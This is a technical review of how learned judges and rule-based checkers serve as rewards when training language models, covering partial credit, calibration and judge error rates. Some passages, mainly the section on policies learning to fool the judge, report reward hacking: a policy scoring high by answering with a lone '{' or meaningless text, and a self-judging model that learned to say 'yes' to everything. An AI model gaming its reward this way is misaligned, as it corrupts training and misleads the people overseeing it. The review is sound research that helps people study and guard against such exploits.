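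Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default setting, which accepted a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. A developer could fix much of this with a few lines of code, so a judge may do better in such comparisons partly because the checker is badly configured. The acceptance rates don't predict how many correct answers a checker will reject in training, because policies don't produce these rewrites equally often.

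### Adding a judge after the checker

Rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer on ordinary mathematics, so a natural design is to keep the answers they accept and send only the answers they reject to a judge. This recovers some correct answers and requires fewer judge calls than judging every response.

Huang and colleagues tried this with Math-Verify and an untuned judge of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and to 57.3 with the judge added. The judge increased training time by 25.7%.

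Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, TinyV, to recognise correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. Using TinyV added about 6% to the cost of training. Compared with Prime Verifier alone, it raised the average score over four tests by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for a mathematical version of the same model.

Most of that gain came from one of the four tests, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues picked because their answers are hard to check. The two models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on that test, but only 0.2 and 1.6 points on average over the other three. Prime Verifier also graded those three, which may have hidden some of the improvement. The training problems favoured TinyV too, because Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 on which the checker was known to reject correct answers.

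A more accurate judge may add little over a basic one. Huang and colleagues compared judges on the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The untuned judge accepted 49% of them, while general-verifier, a model trained for this task, accepted 86%. But the policy trained with general-verifier scored 57.0, slightly below the 57.3 scored by the policy trained with the untuned judge.

Chen and colleagues trained xVerify, a family of judges, on answers from many different models and tests, and every version was over 95% accurate in their evaluation. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a three-billion-parameter version accepted 78% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The policy trained with it scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% with the untuned judge and 15.3% with Math-Verify alone.

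One reason is that Math-Verify alone already accepted 93.5% of correct responses on DeepScaleR, which left little to recover. Adding the untuned judge raised this to 96.8%, and adding general-verifier raised it to 98.7%. A policy can also adapt to the formats a checker accepts. If the checker accepts 0.5 but rejects 1/2, training makes the policy write 0.5 more often, so correct answers are rejected less often even though the checker hasn't changed. These comparisons rest on single training runs, so differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

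### When the policy learns to fool the judge

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned their small judge on about 20,000 examples of answer checking. This made it more accurate on the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, where its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But it was a worse reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for its responses fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted.

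The table shows the effect in three sets of runs, all of which used Math-Verify to check the answers first. The scores come from the best point in each run, so they leave out the worst of the decline. The first two rows are averages over the six mathematics tests, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training problems | Math-Verify alone | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned judge |
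|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

General-verifier helped in all three cases, and most on science, where Math-Verify rejects over half of the correct answers. In two of the three, training with the fine-tuned judge produced a worse policy than training with Math-Verify alone. On science, the policy ended up slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

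Huang and colleagues tested how often a range of judges accept fake answers, using 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44% of the answers that were just an empty symbol such as "{". Larger models usually did better, but the 72-billion-parameter version still accepted 19%. The two xVerify models accepted 0.2%.

xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the more vulnerable judges write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a fake answer can steer this reasoning towards the wrong verdict, and they recommend judges that skip it. In the training run with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's marks. The recommendation is sensible, but xVerify also learned from different data, including many deliberately reformatted answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its robustness comes from skipping the reasoning.

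A judge can be vulnerable to reward hacking even if none occurs during training. The untuned judge accepted 24% of the empty symbols in this test, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness.

### Easy and hard answers

How much a judge helps depends heavily on the form of the answers. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, show this using RLLM, a method in which a language model provides the reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to mark the policy's responses as correct or incorrect, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems whose answers Math-Verify could check reliably, and separately on 3,000 whose answers it could not. The table gives average scores on five sets of competition problems, where the policy averaged 35.2 before training.

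| Training problems | Math-Verify | Judge with reference answer | Judge without reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 39.6 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| Hard to check | 35.7 | 43.2 | 43.4 |

On easily checked problems, the judge's advantage is between one and two points, which could be noise. On hard-to-check problems, it is nearly eight points, mainly because the policy learned almost nothing from Math-Verify's rewards. This is unsurprising, since Aggarwal and colleagues chose those problems because Math-Verify couldn't handle them. The more useful finding is that with a judge, the policy can learn from these problems, and learns more from them than from the easily checked ones.

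The large judge may have done more than match answers better. It has about 19 times as many parameters as the policy and reads the whole response, so it can also penalise bad reasoning. A run with a smaller judge helps separate these effects. With an untuned copy of Qwen3-1.7B judging against the reference answers, the policy still reached 40.7 on the hard problems. This judge was no more capable than the policy, yet it provided about two-thirds of the large judge's gain over Math-Verify.

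Aggarwal and colleagues found an even larger difference on the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 synthetic problems whose answers are objects such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders, once on DeepScaleR and once on this collection. The scores are averages over eight tests in several answer formats. The untrained model scored 13.3.

| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
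|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of grader made little difference on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers. On Principia, the model learned well only when GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, graded its answers. GPT-OSS-120B had also produced the reference answers, by majority vote over eight attempts, which may have made it an unusually good match for this task. But the result also holds on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number and formatting matters little. The score rose from 12.5 to 22.7 with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and fell to 5.5 with Math-Verify.

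Training with general-verifier left the model worse than before. Aggarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that even slightly imperfect judges can do serious damage. Reward hacking is another plausible explanation, because this judge accepted between 4% and 29% of the fake answers in the main categories that Huang and colleagues tested. In Huang and colleagues' own training runs, where Math-Verify checked each answer first, general-verifier helped.

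### Rules that accept wrong answers

Exact verifiers also accept some wrong answers. One checker that Xin tested allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller.

Complicated answers can also reduce checkers' precision, which is high on ordinary mathematics. Aggarwal and colleagues asked people to settle cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. Math-Verify had accepted the answer in 93 of these cases, and people judged 88 of those answers wrong. Because the sample contains only disagreements, it doesn't show how often Math-Verify accepts wrong answers, but it shows that a judge can correct a checker's mistaken passes as well as its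 mistaken fails. A design that sends only rejected answers to the judge can't correct the mistaken passes.

With code, the main problem is that verifiers accept wrong answers. Unit tests check only a program's results, so they rarely reject a correct solution for the way it is written. But they cover only some of the possible inputs, so an incorrect program can pass them all. A 2026 audit by Shreshth Rajan, which Xin cites, found that the tests accept an incorrect fix for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. To correct these errors, a judge would have to find faults in programs that pass, not just re-examine those that fail.

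## When partial credit beats pass or fail

A learned judge usually accepts some correct answers that an exact verifier rejects, and it may also give partial credit. To measure the effect of partial credit alone, researchers have to use the same judge throughout and change only whether it gives graded scores or pass-or-fail verdicts. The experiments that come closest to this show modest gains from partial credit, along with some ties and losses.

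### Four ways to make a graded score

Suppose a problem asks for the roots of x² − 5x + 6 and then for its smallest value. The roots are 2 and 3, and the smallest value is −0.25. A response factorises the expression, gives both roots and correctly places the minimum at x = 2.5, but then slips in the arithmetic and gives the smallest value as 0.25. A verifier that requires both parts to be right gives this response zero. Four kinds of graded score would treat it differently:

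| Method | Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "correct" | r = P("correct") | Depends on the judge | 0.03 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | r = s/10 | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| Share of rubric items met | r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j | (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 | 0.75 |
| Credit for each part | r = (m₁ + … + m_k)/k | (1 + 0)/2 | 0.50 |

The first two scores are invented, since another judge might give different ones. The first method uses the probability that the judge assigns to "correct" as the score, instead of the word it writes. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. In the second method, s is the judge's rating.

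In the rubric formula, c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The four criteria here are the factorisation, the roots, the location of the minimum and its value, all weighted equally. Doubling the weight of the last criterion would lower the score to 0.60.

In the last row, k is the number of parts and m_j is the share of answers in part j that are right. *StructVRM* (Xiangxiang Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to train a model on exam questions with several parts. It also gives a version that averages over all the blanks without grouping them by part. In this example, the first part has two blanks, one for each root, so that version would give 0.67.

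The other three scores are intermediate when a response is partly right, but the probability is the judge's confidence that the answer is right, so it is intermediate when the judge is unsure. A judge that has detected the slip will give this response a probability almost as low as it would give a blank page.

### Changing only the form of the verdict

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of partial credit against pass or fail in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with its own rubric. The judge scored one criterion at a time, either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. Within each comparison, only this scoring format differed. Two policies, two judges, two subjects and two test sets per subject gave 16 comparisons.

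Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they did better in seven of eight, and their average advantage across all eight was 1.1 points out of 100. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, they did better in only three of eight.

If the form of the verdict made no difference, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time, so the overall count is weak evidence. They would win at least seven of eight only 3.5% of the time. But the two test sets for each subject share the same trained policies, so the comparisons aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than these percentages imply. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, ratings won three of four comparisons.

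Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to fewer ties. Their tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that receive identical rewards. If six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a rate of 53.6%. They also measure the share of uniform groups, in which every response receives the same reward. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training set-ups and the share of uniform groups in seven.

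However, the true/false version already gave partial credit, because its reward averaged the verdicts over several criteria. Its tie rates ranged from 26% to 38%, and only 3% to 8% of its groups were uniform. A single pass-or-fail verdict on each response would tie 43% of the pairs in a group of eight if exactly half the responses passed, and more otherwise. The experiment therefore compares two levels of partial credit. Moving from pass or fail to a true/false rubric could matter more, but these runs don't test that change.

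Ties also explain less of partial credit's advantage than they seem to, because a large increase in ties did not noticeably lower scores in a related experiment. Zhang and colleagues had the judge give true/false verdicts without writing a critique first. For Qwen3-1.7B on medicine, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, this raised the share of uniform groups, which give no training signal, from 6% to 39%. The trained policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge wrote a critique.

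GPT-OSS-20B, the better judge, agreed less with the consensus of three stronger models when it gave ratings than when it gave true/false verdicts, in all four of its set-ups. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because a true/false verdict either matches the consensus or doesn't, while a rating that is one point off counts as 90% agreement. So this may not be a case of a less accurate judge training a better policy.

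### Separating the judge from the grading

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, varied both the grader and whether its scores were pass-or-fail or graded. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, and separately on college exam questions from dozens of subjects, including medicine, law and economics. One grader was a rule that passed a response if it contained the reference answer. The graded version of the rule measured word overlap, which is the number of distinct words the response and reference answer share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

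They also used two judges, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a smaller model, RM-7B, which they trained on the larger model's verdicts. Both judges compared the end of the response with the reference answer. For each judge, the reward was either its verdict or its probability of "correct". The table averages their results over three training algorithms. Before training, the policy scored 43.4 on mathematics and 15.0 on the other questions.

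| Grader | Form of score | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Pass or fail | 57.4 | 25.2 |
| Rule | Word overlap | 44.2 | 19.4 |
| 72B judge | Pass or fail | 62.0 | 28.4 |
| 72B judge | Probability | 62.0 | 29.9 |
| RM-7B | Pass or fail | 62.5 | 28.2 |
| RM-7B | Probability | 62.1 | 30.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing the rule with a judge, which adds about five points on mathematics and three on the other subjects, even when the judge only marks answers pass or fail. Having the judge give a probability instead adds less than two points on the other subjects and nothing on mathematics. In the individual comparisons, probabilities did better than pass-or-fail marks in four of six on the other subjects, including one gain from 27.3 to 31.2, and in one of six on mathematics.

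Su and colleagues suggest that the judges were nearly certain about mathematical answers, so their probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and added little information to a pass-or-fail verdict. There is little room for doubt when the answer has a clear form and the judge is given the reference.

Word overlap did worse than the simple rule in all six comparisons, and on mathematics it left the policy barely better than before training. It lowers a correct answer's score for every extra word, so the policy has plenty of score differences to learn from, but many of them have nothing to do with correctness.

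Two features of the experiment favour the judges over the rule. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also marked the final tests, although its marks agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The mathematical reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, so it is hard for a response to contain one exactly. The paper's scaling runs show that the judge scales better than the rule with more data. These runs used only pass-or-fail scores, so they don't support the paper's claim that graded rewards scale better.

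### Checklists and strict passes

Rubrics are a more natural source of partial credit when a task has several requirements. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions. A judge answered each question separately, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. For comparison, they also trained the model with a reward based on the same judge's single pass or fail for the whole response.

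A program can check these instructions exactly, so Dash and colleagues could measure the result without a judge. The table gives scores on IFEval, a test of such instructions.

| Reward | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, one verdict | 80.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, checklist | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one verdict | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, checklist | 85.0 |
| Exact rules | 88.9 |

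The checklist helped the smaller judge by 3.4 points, while the larger judge did slightly better with a single verdict. Exact rules beat both, as one would expect when the rules also define the test.

Dash and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between noise and bias. Averaging several separate judgements cancels some of the judge's random errors, but it also rewards incomplete responses. They compare rewards by how close the resulting update is to the one a perfect strict grader would give. By this measure, the checklist is better for a complete response as long as the judge recognises satisfied items at least as reliably as complete responses. GPT-OSS-20B recognised 87% of satisfied items but 48% of complete responses.

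For an incomplete response, let Δ be the share of items it satisfies and K the number of items. Let t be the judge's recall on single items, f its false-positive rate on single items, and F its false-positive rate on whole responses. The average checklist reward is then f + (t − f)Δ, when a strict grader would give zero. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the checklist is at least as close to the ideal whenever

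(f + (t − f)Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ F

The second term is the remaining noise, which shrinks as the checklist gets longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, t was 0.873, f was 0.283 and F was 0.338. A response that satisfies two thirds of its items gets an average reward of 0.68. The square of that, 0.46, already exceeds F, so the single verdict is closer to the ideal however long the checklist is. With these error rates, the same holds for any incomplete response that satisfies more than about half of its items. The checklist's advantage on this measure comes from complete responses and poor ones, and it does worst on responses that are almost complete.

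This calculation treats all credit for incomplete responses as an error, which leaves out the main argument for partial credit, that it provides a signal when every response in a group is incomplete. The low figure for the judge's recall on whole responses may also be an underestimate. The program checked only things like the number of books in a list, while the judge might reject a list of science fiction because one book seemed to belong to another genre.

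### Comparing rubrics with overall ratings

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with other graded scores, so their results are evidence about which kind of partial credit works best. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one version of the reward, the judge marked each criterion and a formula combined the marks. In another, which worked better overall, the judge read the rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

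These comparisons depend on whether the reward used a reference answer, because a rubric written from a good answer contains some of that answer's content. Rubrics scored higher than plain ratings both without a reference answer (32.0 versus 23.9) and with one (35.9 versus 31.7), and the gap was larger without one. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

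One of their rubrics shows how partial credit can reward a bad answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents but recommends giving only about 150, because correcting the deficit too fast is dangerous. A response that correctly calculates the 780 from the patient's data but recommends giving all of it would satisfy one essential and one important criterion. With the weights used in training, it would earn 1.7 out of 5.3 points, about a third. If the other responses in the group get both the dose and the calculation wrong, training makes this response more likely.

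Weighting the rubric's criteria by importance made little difference. On a subset of HealthBench, the model trained without importance labels scored 38.8, compared with 37.2 for the full rubric and 34.9 for only the essential criteria. On this evidence, covering enough of what makes a good answer matters more than choosing precise weights for the criteria, though the differences are small. Policies can also learn to exploit rubrics, and none of these scores would show that.

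### What a score of 0.8 should mean

A judge that outputs probabilities is calibrated if about 80% of the responses it scores 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. A rubric score of 0.8 means only that the response met criteria carrying 80% of the total weight.

Calibration matters little in standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean score of each prompt's responses and divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages don't depend on the level or scale of the scores. It matters more in methods that skip the division. Suppose a judge scores two responses to one prompt 0.9 and 0.1, and two responses to another prompt 0.55 and 0.45. Without the division, the first pair's advantages are eight times as large, so that pair has a correspondingly larger effect on the policy. This is appropriate if the judge's greater confidence about the first pair is justified, but if the judge is overconfident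 on one kind of question, those questions get too much influence.

The overall level of a judge's scores also matters when a method compares responses across prompts. Su and colleagues normalised rewards over a whole batch rather than over the responses to one prompt. If a judge scored chemistry answers generously, most of them would then look better than average, including wrong ones.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a calibrated judge in training. Their judge has 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a final answer is correct, without seeing the reference. They ask it twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders, and average the results to reduce any preference for the option listed first. They then adjust the averaged probability p with

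r = σ(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. They chose a and b to fit 1,024 labelled responses from four other models, then kept them fixed. Raising b makes every score more generous, and lowering a pulls confident scores back towards the middle.

To measure calibration, they sorted scores into ten bands and compared the average score in each band with the share of responses that were correct. Over 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during training, the average gap was 0.074 for this judge and 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model that used ordinary next-word probabilities. The first judge also ranked the policy's responses better, but in groups with a single correct response, it gave that response the top score only 59% of the time.

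Training Qwen3-1.7B on competition problems with the first judge raised its MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 76.8%, essentially the same as the 76.9% from an exact verifier. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. The other judge reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference between the judges could easily be noise (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +3.1). Both judges also went through the same adjustment, so even a clear difference would not have shown that calibration was the cause.

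Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful reward. If a policy gets 40% of responses right, a judge that scores every response 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy can't learn anything from identical scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore also used measures that favor judges that can tell right responses from wrong ones.

A judge can lose its calibration when the problems or the policy change. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave responses an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. In this run they also added credit for the steps before the first error. Correct responses received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, so the gap was about a third of the exact verifier's. Because this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a smaller gap pushes the policy less strongly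 towards correct responses. The policy reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the exact verifier, although that difference is also within the noise.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting a and b on about a hundred labelled responses to hard problems. This would correct the average score, but it wouldn't help the judge detect errors it currently misses, which may be the larger problem in some fields. On programming tasks, only 74% of the answers it scored above 0.9 before any adjustment were correct.

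### Hard problems, several parts and capable judges

Tasks with several parts are the clearest case for partial credit. Suppose a question has four parts and the policy gets each one right half the time, independently. It then gets all four right once in 16 attempts on average, and 60% of groups of eight attempts contain no fully correct answer. With credit for each part, all eight attempts get the same score in fewer than one group in a thousand.

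*StructVRM* gives some evidence that partial credit helps. Its judge marks each part of an answer separately, and removing it from training lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 79.2 to 76.7. About four-fifths of the loss came from free-form questions, which often combine several parts, and the rest from multiple choice. But the judge also recognises correct answers in unexpected wording, and the experiment doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of partial credit.

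Partial credit can also help by distinguishing between successes. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. With a pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups of rewrites contained any difference in reward. With a graded reward, 44% did, and the share of searches that found the answer in the top three results improved by up to 6%. Only about 18% of the groups had failed completely under the pass-or-fail reward, so in at least half of the groups that gained a difference, every rewrite must have passed. A program computed much of the graded reward from the ranking of the search results, and a judge with a rubric supplied the rest.

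On hard problems with a single answer, a judge's partial credit has more support from theory than from results. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested it on 1,758 mathematics problems that the policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. An exact verifier decided which answers were correct, and each of these received 1. A wrong answer received up to 0.5, depending on how far it got before the judge thought the first error occurred. Between 42% and 51% of groups contained only wrong answers, and partial credit gave all of these a graded signal. The policy scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% using the exact verifier alone, a difference well within the noise. These were single runs of 50 steps, so a real benefit could have gone undetected. Sun and colleagues got a stronger result on a hard factory puzzle, but a program computed the partial credit.

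The judge also has to be good enough to grade the parts. Zhang and colleagues' smaller judge gained little from ratings. When Dash and colleagues used the untrained policy to judge the checklists, training left the policy's IFEval score unchanged at 73.8. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and the same checklists, the score reached 82.4 after the same number of steps. A checklist can make a mediocre judge useful, as the comparison with single verdicts showed, but only if the judge can answer the individual questions.

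The checklist matters about as much as the judge. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, checklists written by the untrained policy led to a score of 75.1, while the true list of requirements led to 85.9. A poor checklist may omit a requirement, combine two into one question, or add something nobody asked for, such as whether the response is engaging.

Dash and colleagues also tried letting the policy judge its own responses while it trained, so each update changed both the writer and the judge. The judge learned to answer "yes" to almost everything, and the IFEval score fell to 55.1 after 400 steps. They then also trained the judge on labelled examples and penalised "yes" answers for responses that had failed part of the checklist. With these safeguards, the score rose to 77.0 after 100 steps.

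## How often judges accept wrong answers

Dash and colleagues' self-trained judge, which answered "yes" to almost everything, is an extreme case. Ordinary judges discriminate much better, but many still accept a large share of wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a grader as a noisy channel with separate error rates for wrong and correct responses. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Judges usually recognise more correct answers than rules do, but this one recognised fewer.

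A false-positive rate of 33.6% matters most in groups where every response is wrong. If the judge accepts each wrong response independently with probability 33.6%, it will accept some and reject others in 96% of such groups of eight. Nearly all of these groups then update the policy, and every update reinforces wrong answers.

### Strict on one test, lenient on another

Some judges err in the opposite direction. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of three reward models before using them in training. For mathematics, they set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and altered numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong. For programming, they did the same with problems from the APPS collection, adding bugs to correct programs. They set a threshold to turn each reward model's score into a pass or fail.

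| Grader | Responses | Wrong accepted | Correct rejected | 1 minus both rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K, half altered | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K, half altered | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS, half with added bugs | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

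The last column shows the factor by which random errors shrink the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong responses. AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model from Nvidia, accepted about 15 of the 747 altered answers, but it rejected about 293 of the 747 correct ones.

A judge's false-positive and false-negative rates both depend on the threshold, and the false-positive rate also depends on how the wrong answers were produced. An altered number usually contradicts the lines around it, so a judge can detect the error without solving the problem. But when a policy misreads the question, the rest of its solution may be internally consistent. The invented scores below show how much the source of the wrong answers can affect the false-positive rate.

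| Responses | Judge's scores | Accepted at 0.6 or above | Accepted at 0.35 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Wrong, with altered numbers | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong, written by the policy | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

With a threshold of 0.6, this judge looks very strict when the wrong answers have altered numbers, since it accepts none of them and rejects two of the five correct answers. On the policy's own mistakes, its false-positive rate at the same threshold is 60%. AceMath-7B-RM shows a similar contrast in practice. In tests for HERO, a method that combines it with an exact verifier, its false-positive rate was between 18% and 46%, depending on the threshold.

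El Mansouri and colleagues' training results also suggest that the rates they measured don't carry over to the policy's own responses. AceMath-7B-RM was a worse reward than Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data for both of the policies they trained without correcting for the errors, although it should have been better judging by the last column of the first table. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% on GSM8K with AceMath-7B-RM and 64.0% with the other model, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 70.9% and 72.6%, respectively.

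### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two research groups have each published a benchmark named VerifyBench. Both benchmarks use human labels to test how well judges compare a response with a reference answer.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the responses correctly. Because half of the responses are correct, the rate of accepting wrong answers and the rate of rejecting correct ones add up to twice the overall error rate, or 8.4%. Like rule-based checkers, judges often rejected correct answers that listed several values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified.

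Yan and colleagues also built a harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, from responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge, GPT-4o, classified 72.6% of these correctly, barely better than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting everything, because 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong.

This low score is weak evidence of how often judges err in training, because Yan and colleagues chose responses that judges disagreed on. At most three of the five judges used to select the responses were right about any one of them, so those judges' average accuracy could hardly exceed 60%. "Hard" here means hard to judge, so a response to an easy problem can count as hard.

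Yan and colleagues attribute the large share of wrong responses in the set to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers, although the pool they sampled from may also have contained more wrong answers than correct ones. For some judges, accuracy alone implies that they accept many wrong responses. Llama-4-Scout, one of the five judges, made 515 mistakes. The set contains only 291 correct responses, so at most 291 of those mistakes can be rejections of correct responses. If every output contained a usable verdict, the judge accepted at least 224 of the 709 wrong responses, or 32%.

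Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, used 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote all the responses, which average 4,553 tokens and often include changes of mind. On mathematics, the judges' accuracy was similar but their recall was very different:

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model | 78.2% | 92.0% |
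| xVerify-9B-C, trained to check answers | 83.0% | 54.1% |

Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of wrong responses that a judge rejects, so it always lies between the two. The general model's accuracy is below its recall, so it rejected less than 78.2% of the wrong responses and misjudged more than 21.8% of them. By the same reasoning, xVerify-9B-C accepted less than 17% of the wrong responses, but it rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Its strictness depends on the subject, since it accepted 92.8% of the correct responses in physics.

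Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are strict, while general models are more inclusive but more likely to accept wrong answers. One trained verifier in their results, General-verifier, is an exception. On mathematics, it had a recall of 88.1% and an accuracy of 68.8%, so it misjudged more than 31% of the wrong responses.

The published figures may contain an error. When Li and colleagues allowed longer outputs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's recall on the same responses fell to 47.5%, while its accuracy barely changed, at 77.9%. This judge outputs only a verdict, so the length limit should have had little effect.

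### What makes judges more lenient

Without a reference answer, a judge that makes the same mistake as the policy will accept the wrong answer. Yan and colleagues retested 12 judges on their standard set without the references, and 11 of them lost between 5.6 and 19.0 points of accuracy. The twelfth, a one-billion-parameter model, had scored below 50% even with the references. Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, so the sum of its two error rates rose from 8.4% to 42.2%.

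These results don't show how much of that increase came from accepting wrong answers and how much from rejecting correct ones. Removing the reference answer also doesn't always make a judge a worse reward. In the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues described earlier, policies learned equally well whether or not the large trained judge had reference answers.

There is better evidence that leniency depends on which model wrote the response. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 14 open models and GPT-4o answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same 15 models then judged the answers without reference answers. A judge saw eight responses from each model to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible.

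As the models writing the answers became stronger, the judges caught far fewer wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17%. Since it then accepted 83% of wrong answers, it could separate right from wrong only if it accepted well over 83% of correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues also show that filtering out responses that a judge marks wrong can make a weaker model nearly as useful as a stronger one. When they used GPT-4o as the judge, filtering closed 75.7% of the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B in the share of remaining answers that were correct, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch.

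Strong writers mostly fail on hard problems, but the difficulty of those problems doesn't seem to explain why the writers' mistakes are harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, and found no consistent relation between difficulty and the share of wrong answers that judges caught.

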